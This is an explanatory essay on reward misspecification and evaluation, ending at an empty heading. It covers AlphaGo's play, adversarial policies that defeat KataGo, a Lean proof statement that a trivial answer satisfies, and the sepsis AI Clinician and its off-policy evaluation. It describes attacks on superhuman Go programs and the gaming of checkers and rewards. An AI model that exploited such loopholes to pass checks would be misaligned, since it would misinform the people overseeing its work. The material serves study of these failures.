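Later in game 2, AlphaGo's move 167 seemed to give Lee a chance to fight back, and commentators called it a blatant mistake. AlphaGo often played moves like this when it was ahead. Commentators tend to judge a move by the points it gains or loses, but AlphaGo's reward was the same for a win by half a point as for a win by 50, so their assessments of a game can differ greatly. The American Go E-Journal reported that professional commentators could not tell who was ahead in game 2, while Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said AlphaGo had estimated a high chance of winning from the midway point.

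Suppose one plan has an 80% chance of winning by 20 points and a second has a 99% chance of winning by 1.5 points. If either plan fails, the player loses by 5 points. The first plan's average margin is 15 points and the second's is about 1.4, so a player who wants the largest average margin should choose the first. AlphaGo's reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which makes the first plan worth 0.6 and the second 0.98, so AlphaGo would choose the second.

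Some slack moves don't make the win safer. In AlphaGo's games against itself, Redmond noticed that the leader sometimes let a lead of 1.5 or 2.5 points shrink to half a point near the end, apparently for no benefit. If every available move wins, they all have the same value under the reward, even if some keep more points than others.

In these cases, AlphaGo and the commentators evaluated the same moves by different goals. AlphaGo's goal was right for this match because only wins counted. If the organizers had paid the players by the point, the same moves would have been a sign of a misspecified reward.

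### The mistakes in game 4

Some of AlphaGo's strange moves were bad. In game 4, AlphaGo was about ten points ahead when Lee played move 78 in an area that seemed settled. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* reports that commentators called the move brilliant and AlphaGo's reply, move 79, a mistake. WGBH (2016) quotes tweets in which Hassabis said that the value network estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and that the estimate did not drop sharply until move 87.

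The reward was correct throughout, but the value network had evaluated the position incorrectly. A correct reply to move 78 would have kept AlphaGo ahead. In June 2016, AlphaGo team member Aja Huang said that the team had fixed the problem and that the program would now answer the move accurately. The rules of Go, which define winning, had not changed.

AlphaGo's play became much worse once its estimated chance of winning had fallen. Kierulf (2016), in *Wishful Thinking*, points to moves 87 and 161, which made threats that Lee could easily refute and lost AlphaGo points or future opportunities. Kierulf connects this collapse to the same feature of the reward that produced the slack moves. A losing player who cares about the margin still has a reason to play well, because losing by 3 points is better than losing by 10, but AlphaGo's reward ignored the margin. If every sensible move has a very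 low chance of winning, small errors in the estimates may decide which move ranks highest, much as they did for the hospital choosing among 25 equally good treatments.

Game 5 is harder to judge. At move 58, AlphaGo made an exchange that left a group of its own stones dead. In his commentary *Game 5*, Fan, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten, calls this foolish for anyone seeking the best move. But he found that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning had barely changed, and concluded that the program was not confused, unlike in game 4. Hassabis seems to have judged the exchange more harshly. Fortune (2016) quotes his tweet that AlphaGo had come back from an "initial big mistake" to win.

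The steady estimate is weak evidence that the exchange was sound, because AlphaGo's estimate was also about 70% when it made its mistake in game 4. Fan's analysis of the board is more convincing. The exchange took away Lee's good answer to AlphaGo's next move, move 60, and AlphaGo gained a large area at the bottom of the board. A strong Go player can check this without relying on AlphaGo's estimate. Even so, Fan thinks AlphaGo may have missed a chance to win the game immediately.

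### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Lee found AlphaGo's weakness during a game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched for weaknesses systematically by training a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but otherwise it could only make legal moves.

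The first adversary took one corner, scattered a few stones through the large area that KataGo controlled, and then passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and that KataGo had won. But under the experiment's computer scoring rules, those stones stayed on the board and prevented KataGo from counting the empty space around them. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search.

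Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) report in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that some Go players doubted whether this was a real exploit of KataGo. Their objection shows that even in Go, the written rules can differ from what people mean by winning. By human standards, the adversary, not KataGo, was exploiting a flawed score. KataGo had mostly trained under the same computer rules, so passing when that lost the game was an ordinary mistake.

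Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing too early and trained another adversary. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds and captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

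Even amateurs can beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges the ring. For most of a typical game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99%, and that estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. He also won after giving KataGo nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

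KataGo had played an enormous number of training games, but large rings of stones seldom arise when it plays itself. It probably learned a shortcut for judging whether a group of stones is safe that works in nearly every ordinary game but fails on these rings. So even unlimited trials correct a program's estimates only for the kinds of positions they contain.

KataGo's developer tried to fix this by starting a small fraction of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary then almost always lost, but adversaries that were trained further found new versions of the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. *Beyond the Board*, an article on the same research, adds one result. Each row of the table shows the adversary's results against one version of KataGo.

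| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
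| Trained through nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |

In the nine-round defence, KataGo learned to beat each adversary before the researchers trained the next. The final version beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one that used another kind of ring won 81% of games against it when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. Training the new adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo. Humans find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo learned about one did not reliably carry over to the next.

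The last defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which might better detect patterns across the whole board. Scientific American reports that an adversary beat this program 78% of the time. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, since a program that only plays copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that both players misjudge.

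An amateur is right to distrust KataGo's evaluation of a large ring of stones, even though KataGo would beat that amateur in almost any ordinary game. A long record of wins is good evidence for a strange move in the kind of position where the program won, but much weaker evidence in a rare position, especially one an opponent has deliberately steered the game into.

### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof can be stronger evidence than a win at Go, because it covers every case of the statement proved, while a game tests only the positions that arise in it. Programs such as Lean can check that each step of a proof follows from the ones before.

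A recent proof contradicted many researchers' expectation that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large n-by-n grids of numbers grows with n. The method taught in schools takes about n³ operations, and decades of research had brought the exponent down to about 2.37. Andreas Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that on November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. By Maier's account, OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved again that it works. The November proof adds that no method can do better, and Lean has checked the exponent. An overseer can accept the result without sharing the AI's intuition or first giving up the experts' intuition.

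But a proof checker can only confirm the statement it is given. Suppose a mathematician asks for two different whole numbers whose difference is zero. No such pair exists, but in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If the mathematician states the request using natural numbers, a program can answer with 3 and 5, and Lean will accept it.

Lean checked the proof correctly in this example, but the formal statement was easier to satisfy than the question the mathematician meant to ask. This is reward misspecification with a perfect checker. Someone who relies on a machine-checked proof can skip the proof but still has to check that the definitions and statement express the intended question.

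## What did the AI Clinician advise, and why did critics object?

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls so low that the organs receive too little oxygen. Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics and keep blood pressure up with intravenous fluids, which add volume to the blood, and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels. They usually aim for a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 millimetres of mercury. Fluids and vasopressors both carry risks. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) reports that as many as two-thirds of sepsis patients end up with too much fluid, which can collect in the lungs, and that research has linked high doses of vasopressors to heart complications and death. Doctors vary widely in how they balance fluids and vasopressors.

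### How the AI Clinician learned

Researchers at Imperial College London and their collaborators introduced the AI Clinician in 2018. They developed it from records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one Boston hospital and tested it on records of 79,073 admissions at 128 US hospitals. It learned only from what doctors had already done and, unlike AlphaGo, could not try out its own decisions.

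The developers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps. Each step contained 48 facts about the patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm grouped similar steps into 750 patient states. For each of the two treatments, the program could choose no dose or one of four dose ranges, which gives 25 combinations.

The developers then counted how often each combination of state and dose led to each possible next state, or to survival or death. They dropped options that doctors had used fewer than five times. From these counts, they estimated T(s′ | s, a), the probability that a patient in state s who receives dose a moves next to state s′.

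The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days, −100 if the patient had died, and 0 at every step before the end. If p is the chance of survival, the expected reward is 200p − 100, so each extra percentage point of survival adds 2 points. The discount factor was 0.99, so a reward 18 steps away, at the end of a full record, kept about 83% of its value.

The value of a dose is then

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

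The sum covers every possible next state s′, R(s′) is the reward for reaching it, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from there. The developers used policy iteration, which starts from a random policy and calculates these values. It then assigns each state the dose with the highest value, recalculates, and repeats until no change improves the result.

### What it advised

On average, the AI Clinician advised less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the test hospitals were on vasopressors 17% of the time, but would have been on them 30% of the time under its policy. When doctors gave a different vasopressor dose than it advised, they gave a lower one in 75% of cases. The developers estimated that the policy would save more patients than the doctors had, but their estimation method also often rated giving no drugs above the doctors' treatment.

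Earlier research gave the advice some independent support, having suggested that low doses of vasopressor, started early, might spare patients excess fluid. The developers also argued that such a program could choose treatments for long-term survival rather than short-term resuscitation targets. A doctor focused on blood pressure over the next hour may therefore disagree with a program designed to improve survival at 90 days, even if both are competent. The developers expected doctors to make the final decisions and called for clinical trials.

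### Objections to the design

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) objected that the program received no reward for restoring blood pressure. Fluids and vasopressors correct low blood pressure in the short term but do not cure the infection. They argued that a program rewarded only for survival could not learn how doses relate to blood pressure. It might therefore give vasopressors to patients whose pressure was already normal, exposing them to the drug's risks for no reason.

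Critics also objected to the four-hour time steps. Vasopressors act almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within one step. If the mean pressure is 50 for one hour and 75 for the next three, the average is about 69, which looks healthy. The record then shows a vasopressor dose alongside a normal pressure, and the program may learn to give vasopressors to patients whose pressure is normal.

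Critics also objected that the model's 750 states are coarse and that it doesn't account for how a patient reached them. One patient's blood pressure may have fallen from 90 to 70 while another's has risen from 50 to 70. If both are in the same state, the model gives them the same advice, even though only one is getting worse.

### A re-creation that left low pressure untreated

Jeter and colleagues asked for the AI Clinician's code in October 2018 but received a link to it only days before they published. They had therefore rebuilt the program from its published description, using data from 5,366 patients in the same Boston database. The rebuilt program recommended no treatment for one patient between hours 20 and 35, although the patient's blood pressure was below 65 for much of that period.

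Unlike the original, this re-creation used one-hour steps, and its patients were sicker. All of them had received both fluids and vasopressors, and 40% died, compared with about 19% within 90 days in the original Boston data. The chart therefore shows what a program of this type can do, not what the AI Clinician would have advised for that patient. On average, the original advised more vasopressor than doctors gave, the opposite of the disagreement in the chart.

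This program used one-hour steps, so four-hour averages cannot have caused its neglect of low blood pressure.

Liu and colleagues found a more likely cause in a similar program of their own. A single state can group sicker patients with healthier ones. Suppose a state contains 100 mildly ill and 100 severely ill patients, and treatment helps both groups.

| | Untreated patients | Survived | Treated patients | Survived |
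|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Severely ill | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| Whole state | 100 | 80 (80%) | 100 | 67 (67%) |

Doctors treat the severely ill more often, so treated patients die more often overall. A program that can't distinguish severely ill patients from the rest will advise against treatment, even though treatment improves survival in both groups. This is called confounding, because severity influences both the treatment and the outcome. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by grouping patients according to the measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome, and by adding the previous 12 hours of treatment to each patient's description.

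### Rare doses and unfinished records

Ji, Oberst and colleagues replicated the AI Clinician with the developers' own code in *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), so their findings apply to it more directly. They looked for states in which its advice was much more aggressive than normal practice. In one such state, most of the patients' measurements were normal. Doctors most often gave 30 millilitres of fluid, just enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The program recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor.

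Doctors had chosen the program's combination in only 6 of 632 cases, and all six patients survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 148 (92%) survived. Six survivors out of six is weak evidence that the aggressive treatment is better. If its true survival rate were also 92%, the chance that all six would survive would be about 60%. Even if the rate were only 80%, the chance would be 26%.

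One patient in this state was recovering well from heart surgery, and her doctors were gently removing fluid. The program would have restarted both treatments, which would probably have increased her risk of fluid in the lungs.

Ji and colleagues also examined the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely followed the AI Clinician's advice. That advice rested on an average of 6.4 cases per state. The usual treatment in 99 of these states included no vasopressor, but the AI Clinician recommended one in 87. These states covered about a quarter of the training data, so some of the AI Clinician's preference for vasopressors may be an artefact of small samples.

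The way the developers prepared the records caused another problem. They cut off each patient's data after 20 steps, even if the patient was still in intensive care, and their code treated the last step as leading straight to survival or death. A critically ill patient on vasopressors could therefore appear to go directly to survival. In the model's simulations, the patient was still on a vasopressor at the end of 53% of the stays that led to discharge and survival, compared with 5% of such stays in the training data.

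The model also seemed to underestimate the drug's effect. In simulations of the heart surgery patient, blood pressure hardly changed in the step after a dose of vasopressor, though her real pressure had risen soon after a dose. This supports the suspicion that the program had not learned how doses relate to pressure.

The developers published further details, including a check of how well the model fitted the data, in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). Ji and colleagues point out that this check compared average lengths of stay, which can match even when the model produces too many very short stays.

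### Is "reward misspecification" the right name?

These objections concern different parts of the design, and a new reward would correct only some of them.

| Objection | Where the fault lies | Could a new reward correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for healthy blood pressure | Reward | Yes, but by changing the goal |
| Survival counts as success even for a patient who wants comfort | Reward | Yes |
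| Four-hour summaries hide brief falls in pressure | State description | No |
| States mix sicker and healthier patients and omit trends | State description | No |
| Some advice rests on a handful of cases | Data | No |
| Unfinished stays count as finished | Data | No |

The AI Clinician's reward is based on survival, which is close to what patients and doctors want. A death scores 200 points less than a survival, so if untreated low blood pressure kills patients, the reward already penalizes it. A program that neglects low blood pressure has made an estimation error by wrongly predicting that patients will live, rather than finding a way to score well while they die.

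A program can learn why blood pressure matters without a separate reward for it. Blood pressure was one of the AI Clinician's 48 variables, so in principle the program could learn that a dose moves patients to a state with higher pressure and that patients in that state survive more often. It would fail to learn this if the states or time steps were too coarse, or the records too poor.

A theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide learning, makes the point more exact. *medR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) explains that, to leave the best policy unchanged, the reward added for moving from state s to state s′ must be γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ scores how healthy a state looks and γ is the discount factor. For example, suppose normal pressure scores 5, low pressure scores 0, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The program earns 5 points when a patient's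 pressure recovers and loses them if it falls again, so it gains nothing by letting the pressure swing up and down.

Policy iteration already finds the best policy for its model of the patient, so adding a reward of this form would not have changed the AI Clinician's advice. A reward for blood pressure could change the advice only by changing the program's objective.

The survival reward can match the goal well and still be hard to learn from, because survival gives little information about the effect of any single dose. Xu and colleagues note that a robust patient may survive poor care and a very sick one may die despite excellent care. The AI Clinician's training set had 13,666 admissions of at most 18 steps each, spread over 18,750 combinations of state and dose, for an average of at most about 13 records per combination. With 13 patients and 19% mortality, an estimated survival rate has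 a standard error of about 11 percentage points, probably far larger than the effect of most dose changes. The program also draws on what happens in later states, which helps but does not remove the difficulty.

In some cases, the survival reward was misspecified. Ji and colleagues describe a man with advanced lung cancer who, with his family and doctors, chose comfort over further aggressive treatment. The developers had tried to exclude patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, but their rule excluded only those who died soon after the data ended, and this man died more than a week later. The reward also gave the same +100 to someone who recovered fully and someone who left hospital dependent on a machine.

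### Intermediate rewards are proxies too

Rewarding blood pressure directly would also be risky, because pressure is only a proxy for recovery, and a vasopressor raises it whether or not the patient benefits. Xu and colleagues warn that a reward of 1 point whenever the mean pressure is between 70 and 80 would probably lead to reward hacking. Earning that bonus at every step could have added 18 points over a full record. Since a percentage point of survival was worth 2 points, the AI Clinician would have favored treatment that kept pressure in that range throughout, even if it lowered the chance of survival by almost 9 percentage points.

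*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) describes two dosing policies trained on records from 47,144 intensive care stays. One policy's reward was based only on pain, while the other's also included deaths up to 30 days after discharge, weighted ten times as heavily. Patients died somewhat more often when their doctors had dosed more like the pain-only policy (a correlation of 0.119) and less often when their doctors had dosed more like the joint policy (−0.316). These correlations do not prove that either policy would cause or prevent deaths, since doctors may have dosed sicker patients differently, but they are a reason not to replace survival with a short-term measure.

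Xu and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake. If a program loses points when a patient dies 60 days after leaving intensive care, it may wrongly learn that stabilizing and discharging the patient was a bad idea.

Many designers therefore combine short-term and final rewards, and the result depends on how they weight them. *DeepEN* (2025), on a program for tube feeding in intensive care, compared intermediate rewards from zero to about half the size of the survival reward. Intermediate rewards about a fifth the size of the survival reward gave the largest estimated reduction in deaths, while larger ones increasingly diverted the program from the goal of survival.

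The size of one penalty can largely determine when a program departs from sepsis guidelines. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) gives 15 points for survival and −15 for death, with smaller rewards for improvements in organ function and in lactate, a chemical that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. It also deducts 10 points for breaking the guidelines, a third of the 30-point gap between survival and death before the researchers rescale the total. A program would then break a guideline only if doing so raised the patient's chance of survival by more than about 33 percentage points. The penalty protects patients from reckless advice, but it would also stop the program from recommending most real improvements on the guidelines.

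Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, tested how much such weights matter for ventilator settings in COVID-19 patients by training policies under six balances of short-term and final rewards. Of the 17,182 policies that did well in a first evaluation, 44% did poorly when the researchers scored them with other balances. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that if small changes to a reward produce very different policies, the study has found a specification problem rather than a best policy.

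### Learning the reward from doctors' notes

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (April 2026), Tan, Chan and colleagues tried to avoid choosing these weights by hand. A language model read the discharge summaries of sepsis patients and scored each stay from 1, for a rapid and possibly avoidable death, to 5, for a good recovery. Three doctors scored 150 of the summaries and agreed with the model about as closely as they agreed with one another.

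The researchers then trained a second model to assign a reward to each treatment step, so that better stays would have higher totals. If two stays have total rewards R₁ and R₂, the basic model gives the probability that the first was better as

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

A stay that scores one point higher than another therefore has about a 73% probability of being better. Training adjusted the rewards to fit the scores from the summaries. It gave more weight to pairs of stays that differed greatly and to summaries with more information about sepsis treatment.

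Tan and colleagues compared this reward with three others, including one based only on survival, using the same learning algorithm for all four. In their data, patients whose treatment differed more from a policy's advice tended to die more often. This link was about equally strong for the new policy and the survival-only policy, but treatment closer to the new policy's advice had the strongest link with faster recovery from shock and more days free of organ support. The survival-only policy tended to be more aggressive, perhaps because its reward did not penalize treatment. The policies ranked the same among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, though the links were weaker.

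These are also associations in old records, so they cannot show that following the new policy would help patients. The learned reward is a proxy too, because it depends on a language model's reading of notes by doctors who already knew how the patient had fared. Lucky outcomes may therefore be scored as good care. Still, the comparison supports a narrower version of the critics' complaint about the reward. A reward based only on survival leaves out the quality of recovery and the burden of treatment, but Tan and colleagues found little sign that it produces worse advice about keeping patients alive.

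## Can records of past treatment show who was right?

Because it would have been unethical to let the AI Clinician treat patients just to see whether it did better than doctors, its developers used records of the doctors' treatment to estimate how patients would have fared under its policy. This method is called off-policy evaluation. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues use sepsis records from the same Boston database to show how it can mislead. Three members of their team also helped develop the AI Clinician.

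### Reweighting past patients

A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. A patient's weight is a product with one term for each step of the record:

w = π_new(a₁ | s₁)/π_doc(a₁ | s₁) × π_new(a₂ | s₂)/π_doc(a₂ | s₂) × …

Here π_new(a | s) is the probability that the new policy gives treatment a to a patient in state s, and π_doc(a | s) is the probability that doctors do.

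Suppose the new policy always gives a certain drug, which doctors give half the time. Each step multiplies the patient's weight by 1/0.5, or 2, if doctors gave the drug, and by 0 if they withheld it. Survival scores 100 and death scores −100.

| Patient | What doctors did | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drug, then drug | 2 × 2 = 4 | 100 |
| B | Drug, then no drug | 2 × 0 = 0 | −100 |
| C | Drug (only one step) | 2 | −100 |

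The average score under the doctors is −33. The basic estimate for the new policy divides the weighted total by the number of patients, which gives (400 − 200)/3, or 67. Weighted importance sampling, which the AI Clinician's developers used, divides by the sum of the weights instead and gives 200/6, or 33.

The basic estimate is right on average if the probabilities are right, but it can vary wildly. If patient C had survived, the estimate would have been 200, twice the highest possible score. Gottesman and colleagues found that estimates of this kind were wrong by many orders of magnitude on real sepsis data. The weighted version stays within the possible range, but *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) explains that it is no longer right on average.

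Both versions leave out patient B, because nobody knows whether a second dose would have saved B. Both also depend heavily on patient A. If A had died, the weighted estimate would have been −100.

### Few patients match a different policy

The effective sample size is the number of records that inform an estimate after reweighting. A common formula is (sum of w)²/(sum of w²), which gives 36/20, or 1.8 patients, in this example. Gottesman and colleagues simply count the patients whose weight is above zero, which gives 2.

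The number of usable records shrinks quickly as stays get longer. If doctors choose what the new policy advises 70% of the time at each step, they will match it at every step in 24% of four-step stays but only about 1% of 13-step stays. The usable records are therefore few, and most come from short stays.

Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy for treating sepsis and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had received the treatment it advised at every step. Those patients stayed for 3.7 four-hour steps on average, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients, who stayed for 6 steps on average.

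With 25 equally weighted patients and 21% mortality, the standard error of an estimated death rate is about 8 percentage points. The AI Clinician's developers had 79,073 test admissions, which at the same rate of matching would include about 500 informative ones, enough for a fairly precise estimate. But more records of this kind would not make the matching patients typical of those who need days of treatment.

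The developers avoided weights of zero by calculating as if their policy would give the advised treatment 99% of the time and another treatment the other 1%. Every patient then has some weight, but often very little. If the 1% is spread evenly over the 24 other treatments, each mismatch makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match on an equally common treatment would.

In their reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues pointed out that in 513 of the 750 patient states, doctors had given the advised treatment more than 5% of the time. This shows that much of the advice had precedent. But doctors who match a policy 5% of the time at each step will match it twice in a row in only one of 400 cases.

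Records with few decision steps can also yield a small effective sample. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke, with two decision steps and six treatments. The effective sample size was only 0.21% of the patients.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes the trade-off that designers therefore face. A policy that imitates doctors stays close to the recorded evidence but doesn't use outcomes. Maximizing estimated value takes outcomes into account, but the policy then drifts towards treatments that can't be verified from the records.

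### Why "never treat" scored best

Gottesman and colleagues also compared their learned policy with the doctors' policy, random treatment and no treatment. Never treating anyone scored best under one weighted estimator.

Only patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors match that policy, and doctors leave patients untreated mainly when they are less ill. In the earlier example of 100 mildly ill and 100 severely ill patients, 80% of the untreated patients survived, compared with 73.5% of all patients. If the records omit severity, importance sampling predicts that withholding treatment from everyone would raise survival to 80%. Survival would actually fall to 65%, because only 90 of the mildly ill and 40 of the severely ill would live.

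If the records include severity, importance sampling gives the right answer, 65%. Doctors left only 20% of the severely ill untreated, so each of those patients gets a weight of 5, while each untreated patient who was mildly ill gets 1.25. The method therefore works only if the recorded state includes whatever led doctors to treat some patients and not others.

The same problem appeared in the AI Clinician's results. Jeter and colleagues noticed that in most of the 500 versions its developers built, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They argued that the AI Clinician's score was also too high, because the scoring method gives almost no weight to difficult cases where the system's advice differed from the doctors' treatment.

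Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug score reflected only the healthiest patients, but denied that this affected the AI Clinician. They argued that if the bias were important, the program would mostly have recommended no treatment, but it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They added that the doctors' policy was closer to the no-drug policy than the AI Clinician's was, yet scored lower than both.

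This reply shows that the AI Clinician did not score well simply by leaving patients untreated, but the score could still be biased. The program learned its advice from a model of how patients change. The developers used importance sampling only afterwards, to choose between versions and evaluate them, so a bias in the evaluation might not appear in the advice. The patients whose treatment matched the policy may also have been unusual in some other way. For example, if doctors gave early vasopressors mainly to patients they expected to recover, a policy of early vasopressors would look better than it was.

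### The U-shaped mortality curve

The developers also offered evidence that did not use weights. They plotted mortality against the difference between the dose each patient received and the dose the AI Clinician advised. The plot was U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the difference was smallest and higher where patients received more or less than the advised dose.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for their own learned policy and also found a U. They then drew it for two plainly bad policies, random treatment and no treatment, and got U-shaped curves again. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

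If a policy never treats anyone, the gap is the dose the patient received. Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, who die more often, so mortality rises with the gap. This increase reflects how ill the patients were, not whether the policy was good.

The other policies have similar curves because of how researchers grouped the doses. Four ranges each contained a quarter of the nonzero doses, and most doses were small. The AI Clinician's fluid ranges were 1–50, 50–180, 180–530 and over 530 millilitres per four hours. Suppose a very sick patient received 2,000 millilitres. The difference between the dose given and the dose advised is 2,000 if a policy advises nothing and 1,900 if it advises 100, so the patient's dose is far from the advice either way.

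The AI Clinician's curve is therefore weak evidence for its advice. An overseer who sees such a curve should ask for the same plot for a random policy. Tan and colleagues partly guarded against this problem when they compared four sepsis rewards, because they measured every policy's distance from the same patients' treatment. Differences in severity could still affect the ranking.

### Different runs and estimators disagree

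A learned policy can change even when the data and the method stay the same. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states with an algorithm that starts from random positions, then learned a policy. When they repeated this from four other starting positions, the new policies chose the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. Policies based on 200 states agreed with the original 14% of the time. Two policies that chose at random among the 25 treatments would agree 4% of the time. Some disagreements with doctors may therefore result from how the algorithm happened to group patients.

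The AI Clinician's developers built 500 versions from different groupings of the patient data and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. Choosing the highest of 500 estimates tends to favor one that is too high by chance, a problem called the optimizer's curse. Testing that version on records from other hospitals, as they did, corrects for chance errors but not for errors common to both sets of records, such as those caused by unrecorded differences in how sick patients were.

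The choice of estimator also matters. A doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction and corrects it with reweighted records. The resulting estimate is less variable but can keep some of the model's bias. Gottesman and colleagues' learned policy seemed better than the doctors' when evaluated this way, but the advantage disappeared with a weighted estimator that used no model.

Later experiments gave similarly unstable results. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, in which random treatment sometimes scored higher than the learned policies, depending on the reward and the evaluation method.

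### What the AI Clinician's score means in deaths

Scores on a scale from −100 to 100 make it hard to see how large a benefit the developers estimated. Before discounting, each percentage point of mortality lowers the score by 2 points, so a score of V implies that (100 − V)/2 percent of patients die. The developers estimated scores of 56.9 for the doctors and 84.5 for the AI Clinician, which imply mortality of about 22% and 8%. By this estimate, changing the doses of two treatments that doctors already use would prevent nearly two-thirds of deaths.

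Discounting makes the estimate even harder to believe. Recorded hospital mortality among the test patients was 16.4%, equivalent to an undiscounted score of 67. Discounting over about 17 steps lowers it to about 57, close to the estimate for the doctors. If patients stayed equally long under the AI Clinician, a score of 84.5 would mean that almost nobody died. The score is less extreme if the matching patients had shorter stays, because discounting would reduce their rewards less. But then part of the apparent benefit would come from which patients matched, not from better treatment.

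Gottesman and colleagues found the same kind of excess in estimates from a learned model of patients. They used a discount factor of 0.95, so the score would be about 50 if every patient survived and stayed the average 13 steps. The model predicted about 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care in fewer than six steps.

Researchers are especially likely to overestimate a policy's value when they judge it by the same value estimates they used to choose its actions. In about 450 training runs on stroke data, Rhee found that such estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from a separately trained evaluation model. Rhee also cites work by Tang and Wiens, who used a sepsis simulator in which the true value of each policy was known. Policy rankings from separate evaluation had a correlation of 0.89 with the true rankings, compared with less than 0.3 for rankings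 from the reused estimates.

An overseer should therefore be suspicious of the AI Clinician's apparent benefit because it is so large. The developers noted that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed. Suppose an overseer expects that changing these doses would typically alter mortality by about 2 percentage points, and that the estimate has a standard error of 5 points. Smith and Winkler's correction would keep 4/(4 + 25), or 14%, of the apparent 14-point benefit, leaving about 2 points. This corrects for random error but not for bias. The advice could still be a modest improvement, but the score is poor evidence of how large the improvement is.

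A later study, *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, estimated a much smaller benefit. It used a doubly robust estimator and reported mortality of 14.5% for doctors. Its estimates for seven policies trained on different rewards ranged from 11.3% to 17.2%, or from about 3 fewer deaths per 100 patients than under doctors to about 3 more. The 11.3% figure is probably still somewhat optimistic, because it is the lowest of seven noisy estimates.

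There may also be little in the records for a program to learn. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained models on data from 33,779 patients to predict how three measures of illness would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. Giving the models the doctors' doses hardly improved the predictions, and shuffling the doses between patients hardly made them worse. The models may have used the doses badly, and a dose could affect survival without much changing these short-term measures. But if the doses had made a large difference to these patients, including them would probably have improved the predictions more.

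### What doctors knew and the records omit

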